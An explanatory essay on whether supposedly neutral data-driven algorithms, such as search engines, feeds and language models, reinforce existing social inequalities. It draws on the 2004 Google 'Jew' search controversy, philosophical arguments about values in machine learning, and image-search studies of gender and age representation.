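# Do "neutral" data-driven algorithms reinforce the status quo instead of the values society wants?

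## What does it mean to call a data-driven algorithm neutral?

A data-driven algorithm is a computer program that learns its behaviour from records of what people did, wrote or chose. Search engines, social media feeds, advertising systems and chatbots all rely on such programs. The companies behind them have often called them neutral, arguing that no employee told the program which view, group or website to favour. Critics reply that a program that copies what people already do will favour whoever is already ahead. They say this reinforces the status quo, meaning the present distribution of positions, attention and attitudes among social groups. The two sides disagree partly about the facts and partly because they mean different things by "neutral".

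### How the programs learn

A recommender is a program that picks the next video or post for a user. It is trained on usage data, which are records of online behaviour such as clicks, searches and viewing time. Its makers give it an objective, a quantity that training should minimise or maximise. Here the objective might be the error in predicting clicks. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers in many small steps until the predicted clicks come close to the recorded ones. When somebody opens the app, the program estimates the probability that they will click on each candidate video, and a further rule turns these predictions into an output, for instance by putting the video with the highest probability at the top. If young men in the records clicked on football, the program shows football to young men, even though nobody wrote an instruction to do so.

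A search engine's ranking system does a similar job for web pages, and the early Google did it mainly with links. *The Google Dilemma* (Grimmelmann, 2008) explains its core method, PageRank, as a kind of voting. Each link to a page counts as a vote for it, and votes from pages that have many votes themselves count for more. In the formula Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, published in 1998, each page divides its own score equally among the pages it links to. Google also used the words in a link. In 2001 a student noticed that a friend's site came first for "Internet rockstar" although the phrase appeared nowhere on it, because other people had used the phrase when they linked there. Engineers wrote the PageRank formula by hand, so it learned less than a modern ranking system does, but the order of the results still came from what people on the web had done.

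A language model, the program inside a chatbot, learns from text by reducing its error in predicting the next word from the words before it. The usual penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that "The nurse said that" continues with "she" 80 times in 100 and with "he" 20 times. If the model gives "she" the probability *p* and "he" the rest, its average penalty is −0.8 log *p* − 0.2 log(1 − *p*), which is smallest at *p* = 0.8. Training therefore pushes the model towards the frequencies in its data. The output also depends on how the program chooses words. It will write "she" 80% of the time if it draws words in proportion to their probabilities, but every time if it always takes the most likely word. Companies then teach the model how to behave in a later stage called post-training, so a finished chatbot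 does not simply copy the patterns in its text.

### The defence that results only reflect the web

In 1996, before Google existed, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum sorted bias in computer systems into three categories (summarised in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). Pre-existing bias comes from social institutions and practices, technical bias comes from technical constraints, and emergent bias arises when people use a system. One of their examples of pre-existing bias was a program that applied the British Nationality Act of 1981. The act counted a woman as the mother of all her children, but a man as the father of only his legitimate children. Because the program applied the law faithfully, it reproduced this unequal treatment. In a search engine, technical bias could come from a results page with room for only ten results, and emergent bias from website owners who plant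 links once they learn that links affect ranking.

Lucas Introna and Nissenbaum later argued in *Shaping the Web* (2000, reprinted 2007) that search engines raise political as well as technical questions, because they systematically exclude some kinds of sites and give prominence to others, partly by design and partly by accident. Granka (2010) reviewed which of their concerns still applied and argued that changes in the technology called for a new way of measuring diversity online.

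The best-known early example of the companies' answer dates from the spring of 2004, when people who typed "Jew" into Google found an antisemitic hate site, Jew Watch, at the top of the results. Google's communications director, David Krane, told the Jewish Journal in *Googling Anti-Semitism* (2004) that "Google merely reflects what is on the Web" and that the company made no manual changes unless a page broke the law. A few weeks later, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Can't Control its Own Engine* (2004) reported another Google statement, that its results "essentially reflect the popular opinion of the Web". Opponents of the site started a petition. Google put a notice above the results that apologised for the upsetting experience, called its ranking "completely objective" and said petitions could not influence it, as Herman reported in *Googling Jew, Christian, Muslim* (2004).

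Google also had a fairly good explanation. *"Jew" in Wikipedia* (Nunberg, 2012) discusses a version of the notice that circulated later, in which the company pointed out that Jewish organisations tend to write "Jewish", while "Jew" on its own often appears in antisemitic writing. Searches for "Judaism" or "Jewish people" gave informative results. Techdirt (2020) adds that Jew Watch was an old site with many inbound links, and that some observers suspected its supporters of planting more. On either account, the site could come first without anyone at Google favouring it.

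Grimmelmann summarises the defence as "don't blame us, the computers did it", and does not accept it. Google's programmers chose the criteria, such as how much a link from a given kind of page is worth, and different criteria would have put a different site first. They also constantly adjust the system so that users find the results useful, which is itself a preference. Grimmelmann compares the "Jew" case with an earlier one. In 2002 Google cut the score of Search King, an Oklahoma web company, from 8 to 4 on its ten-point scale overnight, and Search King sued. This time Google replied, in effect, that if it had adjusted the score by hand, it had good reason, because Search King seemed to be running a scheme of fake links. The court ruled in 2003 that Google's rankings were speech protected by the US Constitution. Grimmelmann thinks the ruling was right, because a search engine that could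 not freely demote sites would be overrun with spam. But if a ranking is Google's own speech, it can hardly be just the popular opinion of the web.

Google did not leave everything alone in 2004 either. The blogger dw, in *Joogle, Part 2* (2004), relayed a finding by the researcher Seth Finkelstein that the site had disappeared from the French and German versions of Google. The news agency JTA reported that Brin wrote to the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights group, and pledged to re-examine how Google classified websites. The company was really defending a distinction between changing one result by hand and changing the rule that produces all of them. That distinction has some merit because it keeps employees from settling scores with particular sites, but the rule is still Google's.

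Google has continued to make this defence. In December 2016, when Holocaust searches caused a similar outcry, Fortune (2016) quoted a Google spokesman as saying that the company removed content only "in very limited cases". In written answers to the US Senate, Google stated that its algorithms do not use "social value" or "social desirability" as factors.

### Three senses of "neutral"

Political philosophers have had a similar debate about state neutrality, and their distinctions apply well to algorithms. Alan Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* (2012) distinguishes a state's intentions in adopting a policy, the policy itself, and the policy's expected effects. A claim of neutrality can be about any of the three.

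Companies that call their algorithms neutral most often mean that their intentions are neutral. In a remark quoted by Northeastern University researchers, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told US lawmakers "We build our products in a neutral way". He then denied any political bias. This definition of neutrality is too broad. Patten imagines legislators who make one religion official only because they expect it to strengthen the state's authority. They neither believe in the religion nor want to promote it, yet few people would call the policy neutral. A company that ranks posts by predicted clicks because clicks sell advertising is in a similar position. Fisher, Appel and colleagues also point out in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that outsiders have no sure way to check intentions.

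"Neutral" can also mean that the same rule applies to everyone. Google promises in *Our Honest Results Policy* that advertisers, business partners and employees' friends get no special treatment. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, argues more generally that human rankers would let their politics influence the results, whereas PageRank applies one set of rules to every page, "regardless of whether those rules are right or wrong". Patten gives an example in which a rule treats everyone the same but doesn't serve them equally well. A town opens a field to any group that wants to play a team sport. Many residents want softball and a handful want cricket. All have the same right to the field, but the softball players get their games while the cricketers never find enough people for a match. Similarly, a rule that counts links lets every page collect them, but a page that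 interests a small or poorly connected group will collect few.

Patten nonetheless regards the town's policy as neutral, and thinks equal treatment is the best sense of the word for states. So an appeal to equal rules is not just an evasion. But he defends equal treatment on the basis of another value, that people should have a fair opportunity to live by their own idea of a good life, and he thinks other considerations can outweigh the duty to be neutral. He also thinks governments have a reason to be neutral that doesn't bind individuals in the same way. It is debatable whether a dominant search company is more like a government or an individual in this respect.

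In the most demanding sense, a neutral algorithm has no effect on who is ahead. Patten objects that almost nothing passes this test, since even basic liberties such as free speech make life harder for dull and unpopular ways of living. Doing nothing also fails because, as Fisher and colleagues note, inaction favours the stronger side. A search engine that listed pages alphabetically would fail too, because it would favour companies whose names come early in the alphabet. Applying the test also requires someone to choose a baseline, because an effect is always a difference from some baseline.

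In 2004 Google could fairly claim that its intentions were neutral and its rules roughly equal. The petitioners were complaining about an effect. Each side could be right in its own sense of "neutral", which is one reason the argument made no progress.

The meaning of "neutral" is even less settled for language models. The White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors in July 2025, but Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that it remains unclear how to define this. Researchers often give chatbots political questionnaires, but nobody has argued that the midpoint of a questionnaire or the average of public opinion is neutral. Stray and colleagues propose to count an answer as neutral when it wins as much approval as possible from people on opposing sides, and equal approval from each. Researchers can measure readers'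 approval, but it doesn't show how an answer affects anyone's position in society.

### One occupation, three percentages

A hypothetical example shows the need for a baseline. Suppose women make up 30% of the workers in an occupation, 20% of the people in web photographs of it, and 10% of the people in an image search engine's top results.

Mirroring means that an output matches a measured fact about society. Distortion means that it departs from that fact, whichever group benefits. Amplification is distortion that widens an existing gap. The engine here took in photographs with 20% women and returned results with 10%, so it amplified the gap. It did not create all of it, because the people who take and publish photographs had already reduced the share from 30% to 20%. How the blame is divided between the photographers and the engine depends on the measure. Each lowered women's share by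 10 percentage points, but the engine cut it by half and the photographers by a third.

Whether the results count as neutral also depends on what they are compared with. The table compares four possible shares of women in the top results with the share in the photographs, the share in the workforce, and an equal split, which is a goal someone might hold rather than a measured fact.

| Women in top results | Compared with web photographs (20%) | Compared with the workforce (30%) | Compared with an equal split (50%) |
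|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Amplification | Amplification | Falls short by 40 points |
| 20% | Mirroring | Amplification, already present in the photographs | Falls short by 30 points |
| 30% | Distortion in women's favour | Mirroring | Falls short by 20 points |
| 50% | Distortion in women's favour | Distortion in women's favour | Meets the aim |

Every row departs from at least one yardstick, so a critic could call any of these engines biased. The word means little unless the critic says which yardstick they are using. Grimmelmann makes the same point about lawsuits, arguing that nobody can call a search engine irresponsible without a baseline for responsible results. The claim that an engine merely reflects the web concerns only the column for photographs. It is true of an engine that shows 20% women and false of one that shows 10%, but in neither case does it settle how the results compare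 with the workforce. The "Jew" results had the same ambiguity. They may well have matched how people who made links used that word, but a link count could not measure what the public thought of Jews.

### Four claims under one complaint

Someone who complains that an algorithm is not neutral may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one often isn't evidence for the others.

The mildest claim is that the algorithm contains values. Supporting it takes an argument about design more than a measurement. The argument has to show that the algorithm's makers could have chosen different data, a different objective or a different output rule, and that their choice favoured some ends over others. Values can also come from users. In *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis*, Bodo, Helberger and colleagues (2017) say that Google's developers hardly ever engage in deliberate racism, and that the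 algorithms "learn and reflect the values of their users". If it is true that an algorithm contains values, the same is probably true of every possible ranking, including an alphabetical one, so the claim cannot by itself show that a particular algorithm protects the status quo.

The claim that an algorithm mirrors society is empirical. Testing it requires comparing the algorithm's output with a figure from outside the system, such as one from a labour survey. People who make this claim sometimes add that the algorithm makes matters worse. Both claims can be true only if they compare the output with different things. For example, an image search engine's results can match the photographs it draws on but understate a group's share of the workforce.

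Researchers can show amplification by measuring the gap in a system's input and again in its output. Entrenchment is harder to show. It happens when the output changes people, or the data that later systems learn from, so that a gap lasts longer than it otherwise would. Showing this requires a comparison with what would have happened if the algorithm had been absent or different, which usually means running an experiment. Amplification and entrenchment can also occur separately. If an occupation is 30% women, results with exactly 30% women don't amplify the gap, but they might put some young women off the occupation and so help to hold the share at 30%. Results with 10% women would amplify the gap, yet might have no effect on anyone's career.

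The last claim, that the algorithm ought to be changed, does not follow from any of the others. A person can accept that a search engine mirrors the workforce perfectly and still want it to show more women, while another can accept that it distorts the workforce and think the distortion harmless. Supporting the claim requires a moral premise about what the output should be like, some evidence that the change would work, and a reason why whoever makes the change has the right to. In 2004 a few determined campaigners avoided the last requirement by changing the data while Google's rule stayed the same. One Jewish activist asked people across the web to link the word "Jew" to its Wikipedia article, neo-Nazi sites organised links of their own in reply, and the Wikipedia side won.

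## Why might learning from what people do be a choice of values?

The campaigners of 2004 objected to a single search result. Philosophers and social scientists have made a much broader case, that building any program which learns from people's behaviour involves a choice of values. No one work states the whole argument, but its parts fit together roughly like this:

1. Records of behaviour never settle by themselves which general pattern a program should learn, so its makers have to add assumptions.
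2. A program that acts on its predictions needs a rule for how much evidence is enough, and that rule depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.
3. The fact that people behave in a certain way does not show that they should, so a decision to copy them needs a reason from outside the records.
4. Makers who try to stay neutral about these matters end up siding with existing arrangements.
5. Therefore a data-driven algorithm contains values even if its makers want it to be neutral, and those values favour the status quo.

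Premises 1 to 3 support the claim that the algorithm contains values. The claim about the status quo depends on premise 4, which is the weakest of the four.

### Data do not pick a generalisation

Gabbrielle Johnson argues in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024) that even a superhuman engineer, immune to commercial pressure and self-interest, could not build a value-free algorithm for use in the real world. Her argument starts from underdetermination, the idea in philosophy of science that any finite body of evidence fits more than one general conclusion.

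Suppose a video app has shown a football clip to 1,000 men, of whom 300 clicked, and has never shown it to a woman (the numbers are invented). A program built on the assumption that women respond to clips as men do would predict that 30% of women would click. One built on the assumption that women will respond to football as they have responded to other sports might predict 5%. Both programs fit all the company's records, but women will see football often under the first assumption and hardly ever under the second. The company could find out which is right by showing the clip to some women, but it would still need an assumption to make predictions about next month's clips or next month's women. The most basic such assumption is that the future will be like the past. Johnson notes that, on a blunt analysis, this assumption alone explains algorithmic bias, because a program that projects a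 past shaped by injustice into the future will make predictions that reflect the injustice.

An engineer can reply that assumptions aren't values, or at least not worrying ones. Scientists choose between theories by standards such as accuracy, consistency, simplicity and breadth of scope, a list that goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Philosophers call these epistemic values because they are supposed to lead towards the truth. Perhaps an algorithm can be value-free in the sense that its makers follow only these standards.

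Johnson answers with an argument from the feminist philosopher Helen Longino. One standard on Kuhn's list is agreement with what other scientists already accept. Longino points out that where accepted theories have helped to keep women in a lower position, a scientist might have good reason to prefer novelty. Choosing between the two standards is then partly a social and political decision. Johnson's own example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which US regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. The trials had ignored average differences in metabolism. The researchers had made the simpler assumption that everyone has one kind of body, and they had a man's body in mind. Twenty years later, researchers found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice the dose they should, which left many women with enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to impair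 their driving.

Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning* (2025), finds this reasoning too quick. Engineers often adopt an assumption because they believe it is true of the problem at hand. When Yann LeCun and colleagues built a program to read handwritten digits from US mail in 1989, they relied on a belief about images, that a feature detector useful in one part of an image will probably be useful in other parts too. They made other choices for computing convenience. For example, they measured error by squaring the gap between the program's output and the right answer, instead of counting mistakes, because their training method needed a penalty that changes smoothly.

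Sterkenburg still agrees with Johnson that purely epistemic standards cannot settle every design decision. The evidence did not require LeCun's team to use squared error, for example. But a preference for convenient mathematics is very different from a view about who should be ahead in society. The Ambien case shows that a simplifying assumption can hurt a group of people, and engineers should look out for such cases, but it doesn't show that every simplifying assumption does.

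Search engines make a stronger case for premise 1 because their aim is vague. Phillips-Brown (2023), in *Algorithmic neutrality*, takes that aim to be relevance and argues that relevance has several dimensions. For example, a child might search for "hurricane" out of simple curiosity. One page explains in detail how hurricanes form and discusses Hurricane Hortense, which few people remember. Another is brief and less informative, but it discusses Katrina, which people talk about far more. The idea of relevance doesn't determine how to weigh these advantages, yet the search engine has to put one page first.

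Even choosing at random involves a choice of values. Phillips-Brown imagines a newspaper that can interview only one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans, and picks by drawing lots. If it draws among all six, each candidate has a one-in-six chance, but the chance that a Republican gets the interview is four in six. If it draws a party first and then a candidate from that party, the parties have equal chances, but each Democrat has a one-in-four chance and each Republican only one in eight. The newspaper has to decide whether to treat candidates or parties equally.

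### How sure is sure enough?

The argument for premise 2 predates machine learning. Richard Rudner, in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), observed that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered what probability of an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project scientists had been willing to accept when they set off the first atomic bomb.

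Philosophers call the chance of such mistakes inductive risk. Heather Douglas, who revived the argument in 2000, added that scientists speak with authority, so they must also consider what will happen when other people act on their errors. Johnson applies the argument to algorithms. A program that recognises human shapes is accurate enough at 75% if it only switches on the lights in an office, but it has to be nearly perfect if it stops a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians.

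The value judgement comes in deciding how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a program estimates the probability *p* that a post is harassment, and the platform hides every post the program flags. Let the harm of hiding an innocent post (a false alarm) be 1, and the harm of leaving a harassing post up (a missed case) be 4. The expected harm is 1 − *p* if the program flags the post and 4*p* if it doesn't. Flagging is therefore better when 4*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5.

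If 100 posts each have a 0.3 probability of being harassment, about 30 will be harassment and 70 will be innocent. Hiding them all does 70 units of harm, one for each innocent post. If leaving up a harassing post is four times as bad as hiding an innocent one, leaving them all up does 30 × 4 = 120 units, so the platform should hide them. If the two mistakes are equally bad, leaving them all up does only 30 units, so the platform should leave them up, even though the posts and predictions are the same.

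The company can't get the 4 from a dataset. It could work out from its moderators' past decisions how heavily they weighed each mistake, but that would only show what the moderators thought, and the company would still have to decide whether to agree with them. It also can't avoid the question by declining to set any weights. If it simply flags everything that is more likely than not to be harassment, it uses a threshold of 0.5 and treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

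The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave the best-known reply to Rudner in 1956. He suggested that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can state probabilities and let other people decide what to do. On this view, scientists can predict an outcome without endorsing it, just as a forecaster can predict rain without wanting it. Johnson considers how this reply would apply to COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant in a US court will reoffend. According to its maker's guide, the risk score is part of an early stage called assessment, and the people handling the case do the interpretation and planning afterwards. A defender of the program could say that any value judgements belong to those later stages.

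Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that stating a probability of 0.3 already means accepting a hypothesis, that 0.3 is the right number. Jeffrey's defenders answer that having a degree of confidence isn't the same as accepting a hypothesis. Johnson grants this for the sake of argument, because most programs in use do more than state probabilities. They classify and rank people and posts. She adds that studies indicate risk scores sway judges, even when the judges make the final decision.

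Jeffrey's view seems right about a forecast that nobody has yet acted on, but a feed acts on its forecasts when it chooses which video to put at the top. One way to rank videos is to multiply the probability of a click by how much that click is worth. Ranking by probability alone gives the same order as counting every click as equally worthwhile, whether it leads to a hoax or a piano lesson, so a feed can reflect a value judgment even when its predictions are neutral.

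### From what people do to what they should do

Premise 3 concerns the step from "is" to "ought". Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate it with the obviously bad argument that because few people tell the truth, not telling the truth is ethical. Whether or not the conclusion is true, the premise doesn't support it, because how common lying is and whether it is wrong are separate matters. An argument needs at least one moral premise to support a moral conclusion. Philosophers often call leaving it out the naturalistic fallacy, a term G. E. Moore coined in 1903.

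Kim and colleagues use this point to divide research on value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values, into two kinds. Mimetic alignment imitates what people do or say, as recorded in their choices, survey answers, online behaviour or language. A feed that learns from clicks is mimetic in this sense. Anchored alignment ties a machine's behaviour to things that are valuable in themselves, such as honesty, fairness or health. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would always be honest, apart from the usual exceptions, such as lying to an armed madman who asks where your spouse is.

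Kim and colleagues' examples of imitation going wrong include Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it began to reply in kind, and Microsoft shut it down. Amazon spent four years on a program to review job applications and halted it in 2018, after realising that its data came mainly from men and had skewed the predictions. Imitation can also go well, as when a robotic wheelchair learned to keep to the right by observing pedestrians. But they point out that on a crowded New York street it might have learned to jostle people and become a "demon wheelchair". It behaved well because its designers had given it well-behaved people to imitate, so the designers' own standards had already shaped what it learned.

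Someone could fill the gap by adding the moral premise that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues accept that this makes the argument valid, but they think the premise is poor. Most people cheat a little, and a machine that copied them would cheat too. People don't want all the values they observe in others. Taking a vote doesn't guarantee good values either. At a constitutional convention in the 1830s, Pennsylvania's delegates voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the right to vote.

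*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) distinguishes between "human values" in the sense of what people regard as desirable and in the sense of ethical principles, which observation alone can't establish. A company that studies clicks to learn what its users like may misread the clicks, but it commits a fallacy only if it concludes from the result alone what it ought to promote.

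The is-ought argument proves less than critics sometimes suppose. A fallacy is a flaw in an argument, and Tay made no argument about whether racism was acceptable. If anyone committed a fallacy, it was whoever thought that copying Twitter users needed no justification. There may also be a good moral premise for copying a behaviour even if the data doesn't contain one. Keeping to the right, for example, is worth copying because it prevents collisions. The argument shows that anyone who copies human behaviour needs a reason for doing so, but in many cases the reason will be easy to give.

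### Are the values in the tool or in the people?

The philosopher Joseph Pitt denies that technology contains values. Miller reconstructs his argument in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021). If objects contained values in any interesting sense, we should be able to find the values by examining the objects. We can't, so either the values aren't there or the claim that they are is trivial. Pitt's example is a set of road bridges on Long Island. According to a famous story, which historians dispute, the planner Robert Moses had them built low to keep out buses and the Black passengers who relied on public transport. Pitt asks where the blueprint shows this value. The bridge's height is one of many numbers on it, and nothing marks that number as racist. Pitt defines a value as an endorsement that motivates action, so he thinks only people can have values.

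His challenge applies rather well to machine learning. A trained recommender consists largely of numbers, and someone who read them one by one would be unlikely to find anything that looked like a preference for men or for the rich.

Miller replies that some features of an object make sense only given a purpose. For example, the high bars that divide a city bench into separate seats keep homeless people from sleeping on it. If a feature is needed for a purpose that involves values, and has no other reasonable justification, Miller would say that the object embodies those values. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, finds some of Miller's objections to Pitt unconvincing but also rejects Pitt's conclusion. A purely physical description of a bridge or a hammer leaves out that somebody made it to do something, which is what makes it an artefact. Observers can learn about an artefact's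 values by finding out what it is for. This should be easier with an algorithm than with a bridge, because the algorithm's makers have to write down its objective.

Heyndels also points out that a single counterexample would refute Pitt, who holds that technological objects *cannot* embody values. Other objects may still be neutral, so refuting Pitt does not show whether a particular search engine is neutral.

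Even if only people can have values, the decision to learn from behaviour would still be a choice of values. Before users open a feed, the company has already chosen what the program learns from and how it ranks the results, so the values behind those decisions would belong to the people at the company. People who think technology is neutral tend to compare it to a hammer, which can do good or harm depending on who holds it, but users don't have that kind of control over a feed. Sterkenburg treats the statement that an algorithm is value-laden as a statement about its engineers' choices, and Pitt could accept it in that form.

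### The case for restraint

A designer can admit all this and still argue that following what people do, instead of what the designer thinks they should do, can be a way of respecting them. Phillips-Brown quotes Grimmelmann, who argued along these lines about the searches for "Jew". Some users want to read antisemitic pages and others don't, and Grimmelmann regards telling users what they should see as "a serious intrusion of personal autonomy".

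Phillips-Brown doesn't say whether he is right, but clarifies the disagreement by distinguishing two ways other values can affect rankings. They can override relevance, putting a less relevant page above a more relevant one, or they can break a deadlock between pages when neither is more relevant overall. Search engines can't avoid breaking deadlocks, but they don't have to override relevance. Hardly anyone minds if they do so to block images of child abuse. But the European Union fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service over competitors. The dispute about antisemitic pages is over whether social justice is a good enough reason to override relevance when doing so limits what users can find for themselves.

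Designers who learn from what people do because they don't trust their own judgement about what millions of people should read aren't being neutral, since they put users' autonomy ahead of other aims. Their restraint is still reasonable, because imposing their own judgement has dangers too. *Data Science as Political Action* (Green, 2018), a sharp critique of neutrality, also warns that democracy suffers when unelected technical experts make important public decisions out of sight.

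But restraint mainly shows respect for the people whose behaviour the program follows, and less for those who are affected by its output without having chosen anything. For example, the women whose applications Amazon's program would have assessed had no say in whose records it learned from.

### Is neutrality conservative?

Green argues that trying to be neutral is a political position, and a "fundamentally conservative one". By this he means that it preserves the status quo, not that it favors a party. He reasons that people tend to see existing arrangements as normal, so they notice politics only when somebody challenges those arrangements. Resisting reform or doing nothing is just as political as pursuing reform.

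Green's main example is predictive policing, in which software forecasts crime from police records. The usual criticism is that police have patrolled minority neighbourhoods more heavily and so recorded more crime there. Green also questions what counts as crime. He reports that wage theft, where employers withhold pay they legally owe, takes far more money than all other kinds of theft combined. Police rarely enforce the law against it, so it doesn't come up in discussions of predictive policing. An engineer who builds software to forecast burglaries has accepted existing police priorities, whether or not he has thought about them.

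The sociologist Mike Zajko (2020), in *Conservative AI and social inequality*, calls an approach to AI conservative if it maintains the existing social, political and economic order, and radical if it tries to change that order. He thinks conservatism is the default because the largest technology companies do well under present arrangements, start-ups hope one of those companies will buy them, and academic researchers need funding. Developers also have to justify changing the existing order, but not maintaining it. Zajko also thinks better data won't solve the problem, because an algorithm can be perfectly accurate about an unequal society and still reinforce the inequality.

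Zajko concedes that parts of the existing order are worth keeping and that radical change can be dangerous, points that Green's blunter statements leave out. He objects to a conservative default because it rules out alternatives that might have been better. This claim is more modest than Green's and easier to defend.

One of Green's own examples counts against the stronger claim. When cars arrived in large numbers on American streets in the 1920s, many cities turned to traffic engineers as disinterested experts. Believing that traffic efficiency benefited everyone, the engineers retimed the signals so that cars could flow freely, which helped to turn the streets into roads where pedestrians did not belong. Green is right that the engineers weren't neutral, but they helped to overturn the status quo. Green could answer that the change favoured people who could afford cars. But "status quo"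 would then mean the advantage of whichever group has more power, rather than existing arrangements, and the critic would have to show in each case which group that is and how it gained.

The claim that neutral algorithms support the status quo could also become true by definition. If everything short of a direct challenge counts as support, then spam filters and weather apps support the status quo too, and the claim would not show how much difference any of them makes.

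### From containing values to favouring the status quo

The critics' argument has a gap, because a value judgement in an algorithm can work for or against the status quo. Phillips-Brown describes a search engine whose makers have no interest in politics but give a lot of weight to how prominent a subject is. Pages about a small party, the P Party, therefore rank low, which makes the party even harder to notice. Its members have grounds for complaint, since the makers could just as well have given prominence less weight. Either setting involves a judgement about what matters, but only the first favours parties that are already well known. Phillips-Brown also imagines a search engine that puts Black-owned businesses first when their pages tie with those of white-owned businesses. Its values are more obvious than those of most search engines, and they work against an existing inequality.

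The same is true of error costs. Lowering the threshold for harassment from 0.5 to 0.2 gives more protection to the people who receive abuse and less to the people who post. Which threshold helps the better-off group depends on who sends the abuse, who receives it and whose innocent posts the program tends to flag. It is hard to see how the squared error in LeCun's digit reader favours any social group.

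Johnson comes closest to showing that learning from what people do is a choice of values. She argues that in an unequal society, a program that uses existing patterns will inherit what is objectionable in them, while a program that ignores those patterns will fail to predict what happens there. This is a better argument than the general claim that neutrality is conservative, because it identifies a mechanism. Programs are usually optimized for accuracy, and where inequality helps prediction, a program becomes more accurate by learning it.

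Even so, a program can predict a gap between groups without preserving it. Johnson mentions that a judge could use a COMPAS score to decide who gets bail or who should get help staying out of trouble. A high score would be equally accurate in both cases, but it would keep a poor defendant in jail in the first and bring him support in the second. A critic who argues that a choice of values reinforces the status quo therefore has to show that the data contain a gap between groups, that the objective rewards the program for reproducing it, and that people use the output in a way that keeps the gap open.

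## Do search results mirror society or distort it?

Image search offers a fairly direct way to test whether an algorithm reflects inequality in society or exaggerates it. Researchers can count the women and men in the results for "doctor" and compare the proportions with labour statistics. Text is harder to test because there is no official figure for how often web pages should call a doctor "he". Most of the evidence therefore comes from images, and most of it is about gender.

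The best-known early complaint was also about race. In 2011 Safiya Noble, then a doctoral student, typed "black girls" into Google and found pornography on the first page. In her book *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), she argues that search engines reproduce the prejudices of society and of their makers, and rejects Google's habit of blaming the people who publish and search for pages. Her examples show that an innocent query can produce degrading results, but not how often this happens. Google's results for the query had changed by the time the book came out.

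### Pictures of people at work

Systematic counts of gender in image search began with Kay, Matuszek and Munson's *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015). They compared Google's top 100 images for each of 45 occupations with US labour figures. The searches date from July 2013, according to the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015). They found that the images exaggerated stereotypes, making mostly male jobs look even more male and mostly female jobs even more female. The images also showed too few women overall.

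A larger study in 2018 confirmed only one of these findings. Pew Research Center's *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* found that image results overrepresented men for most of the jobs it examined. Valley News put the figure at 57% of occupations and noted that men dominated the pictures even for bartenders and probation officers, most of whom are women. But the pictures were less segregated by gender than the jobs. According to HR Dive, at least 80% of the workers were of one gender in 38% of the occupations, while only 21% of the image searches were that lopsided.

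These findings are compatible. In a made-up example, women are 90% of nurses and 10% of engineers, but 70% of the nurses and 20% of the engineers in the pictures. Women's average share across the two jobs falls from 50% to 45%, so the pictures underrepresent women. The gap between the jobs also falls, from 80 percentage points to 50, so the pictures are less stereotyped than reality. Critics who say that image search exaggerates gender inequality need to specify whether they mean women's overall share or the gap between jobs.

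Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues ran a much larger study, *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024). In August 2020 they collected Google's top 100 images for each of 3,495 words for kinds of people, from "doctor" to "neighbour", and hired 6,392 people to label the faces. They scored each word from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men). For the 685 occupations they could match to US labour figures, the average score was 0.15 in the pictures (57.5% men) and 0.08 in the workforce (54% men). The pictures therefore overstated men's share by about 3.5 percentage points on average, a modest distortion.

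The same occupations averaged about 0 in text from Google News, where the researchers scored each job by how closely its name was associated with words such as "he" and "she". They conclude that pictures are more biased than text, which is right if bias means distance from an equal split. Compared with the workforce, though, the text leaned towards women about as much as the pictures leaned towards men. The two scales also aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers rescaled the text scores so that the most female word was at −1 and the most male at 1.

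They also asked 2,500 people which gender they expected to find in each category. Across all categories, the pictures were only 0.025 more male than people expected, while the text was 0.084 less male. So the pictures may mirror what people assume more closely than they mirror who does the work.

### An age gap that the workforce lacks

The clearest case of distortion concerns age. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, examined about 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, the film database IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. Women looked younger than men on all five platforms. But US census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men, and occupations with more women did not have a significantly younger or older workforce in any year from 2011 to 2023.

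People judged most of these ages by looking at faces, and make-up or retouching could make women look younger than they are. The researchers therefore also used photographs of celebrities whose birth dates are public. Women were on average 6.5 years younger than men on IMDb, 5.35 years younger in Google Images and 3.27 years younger on Wikipedia. Mistaken guesses can't explain these gaps. The researchers acknowledge that casting and fame probably can, so the celebrity photographs are weaker evidence about ordinary jobs.

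The comparison with the workforce is rough because no census table gives workers' ages by both gender and occupation. The researchers instead sorted 867 occupations into five broad industries and compared those. The age patterns in the pictures and the census had a positive but very weak correlation (*r* = 0.13, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match). In sales, services and production, women were older than men in every census year examined, while Google's pictures showed the men as older. This is good evidence that the pictures don't mirror the workforce as a whole, but it can't show how far they misrepresent any single occupation, because each industry contains many different jobs.

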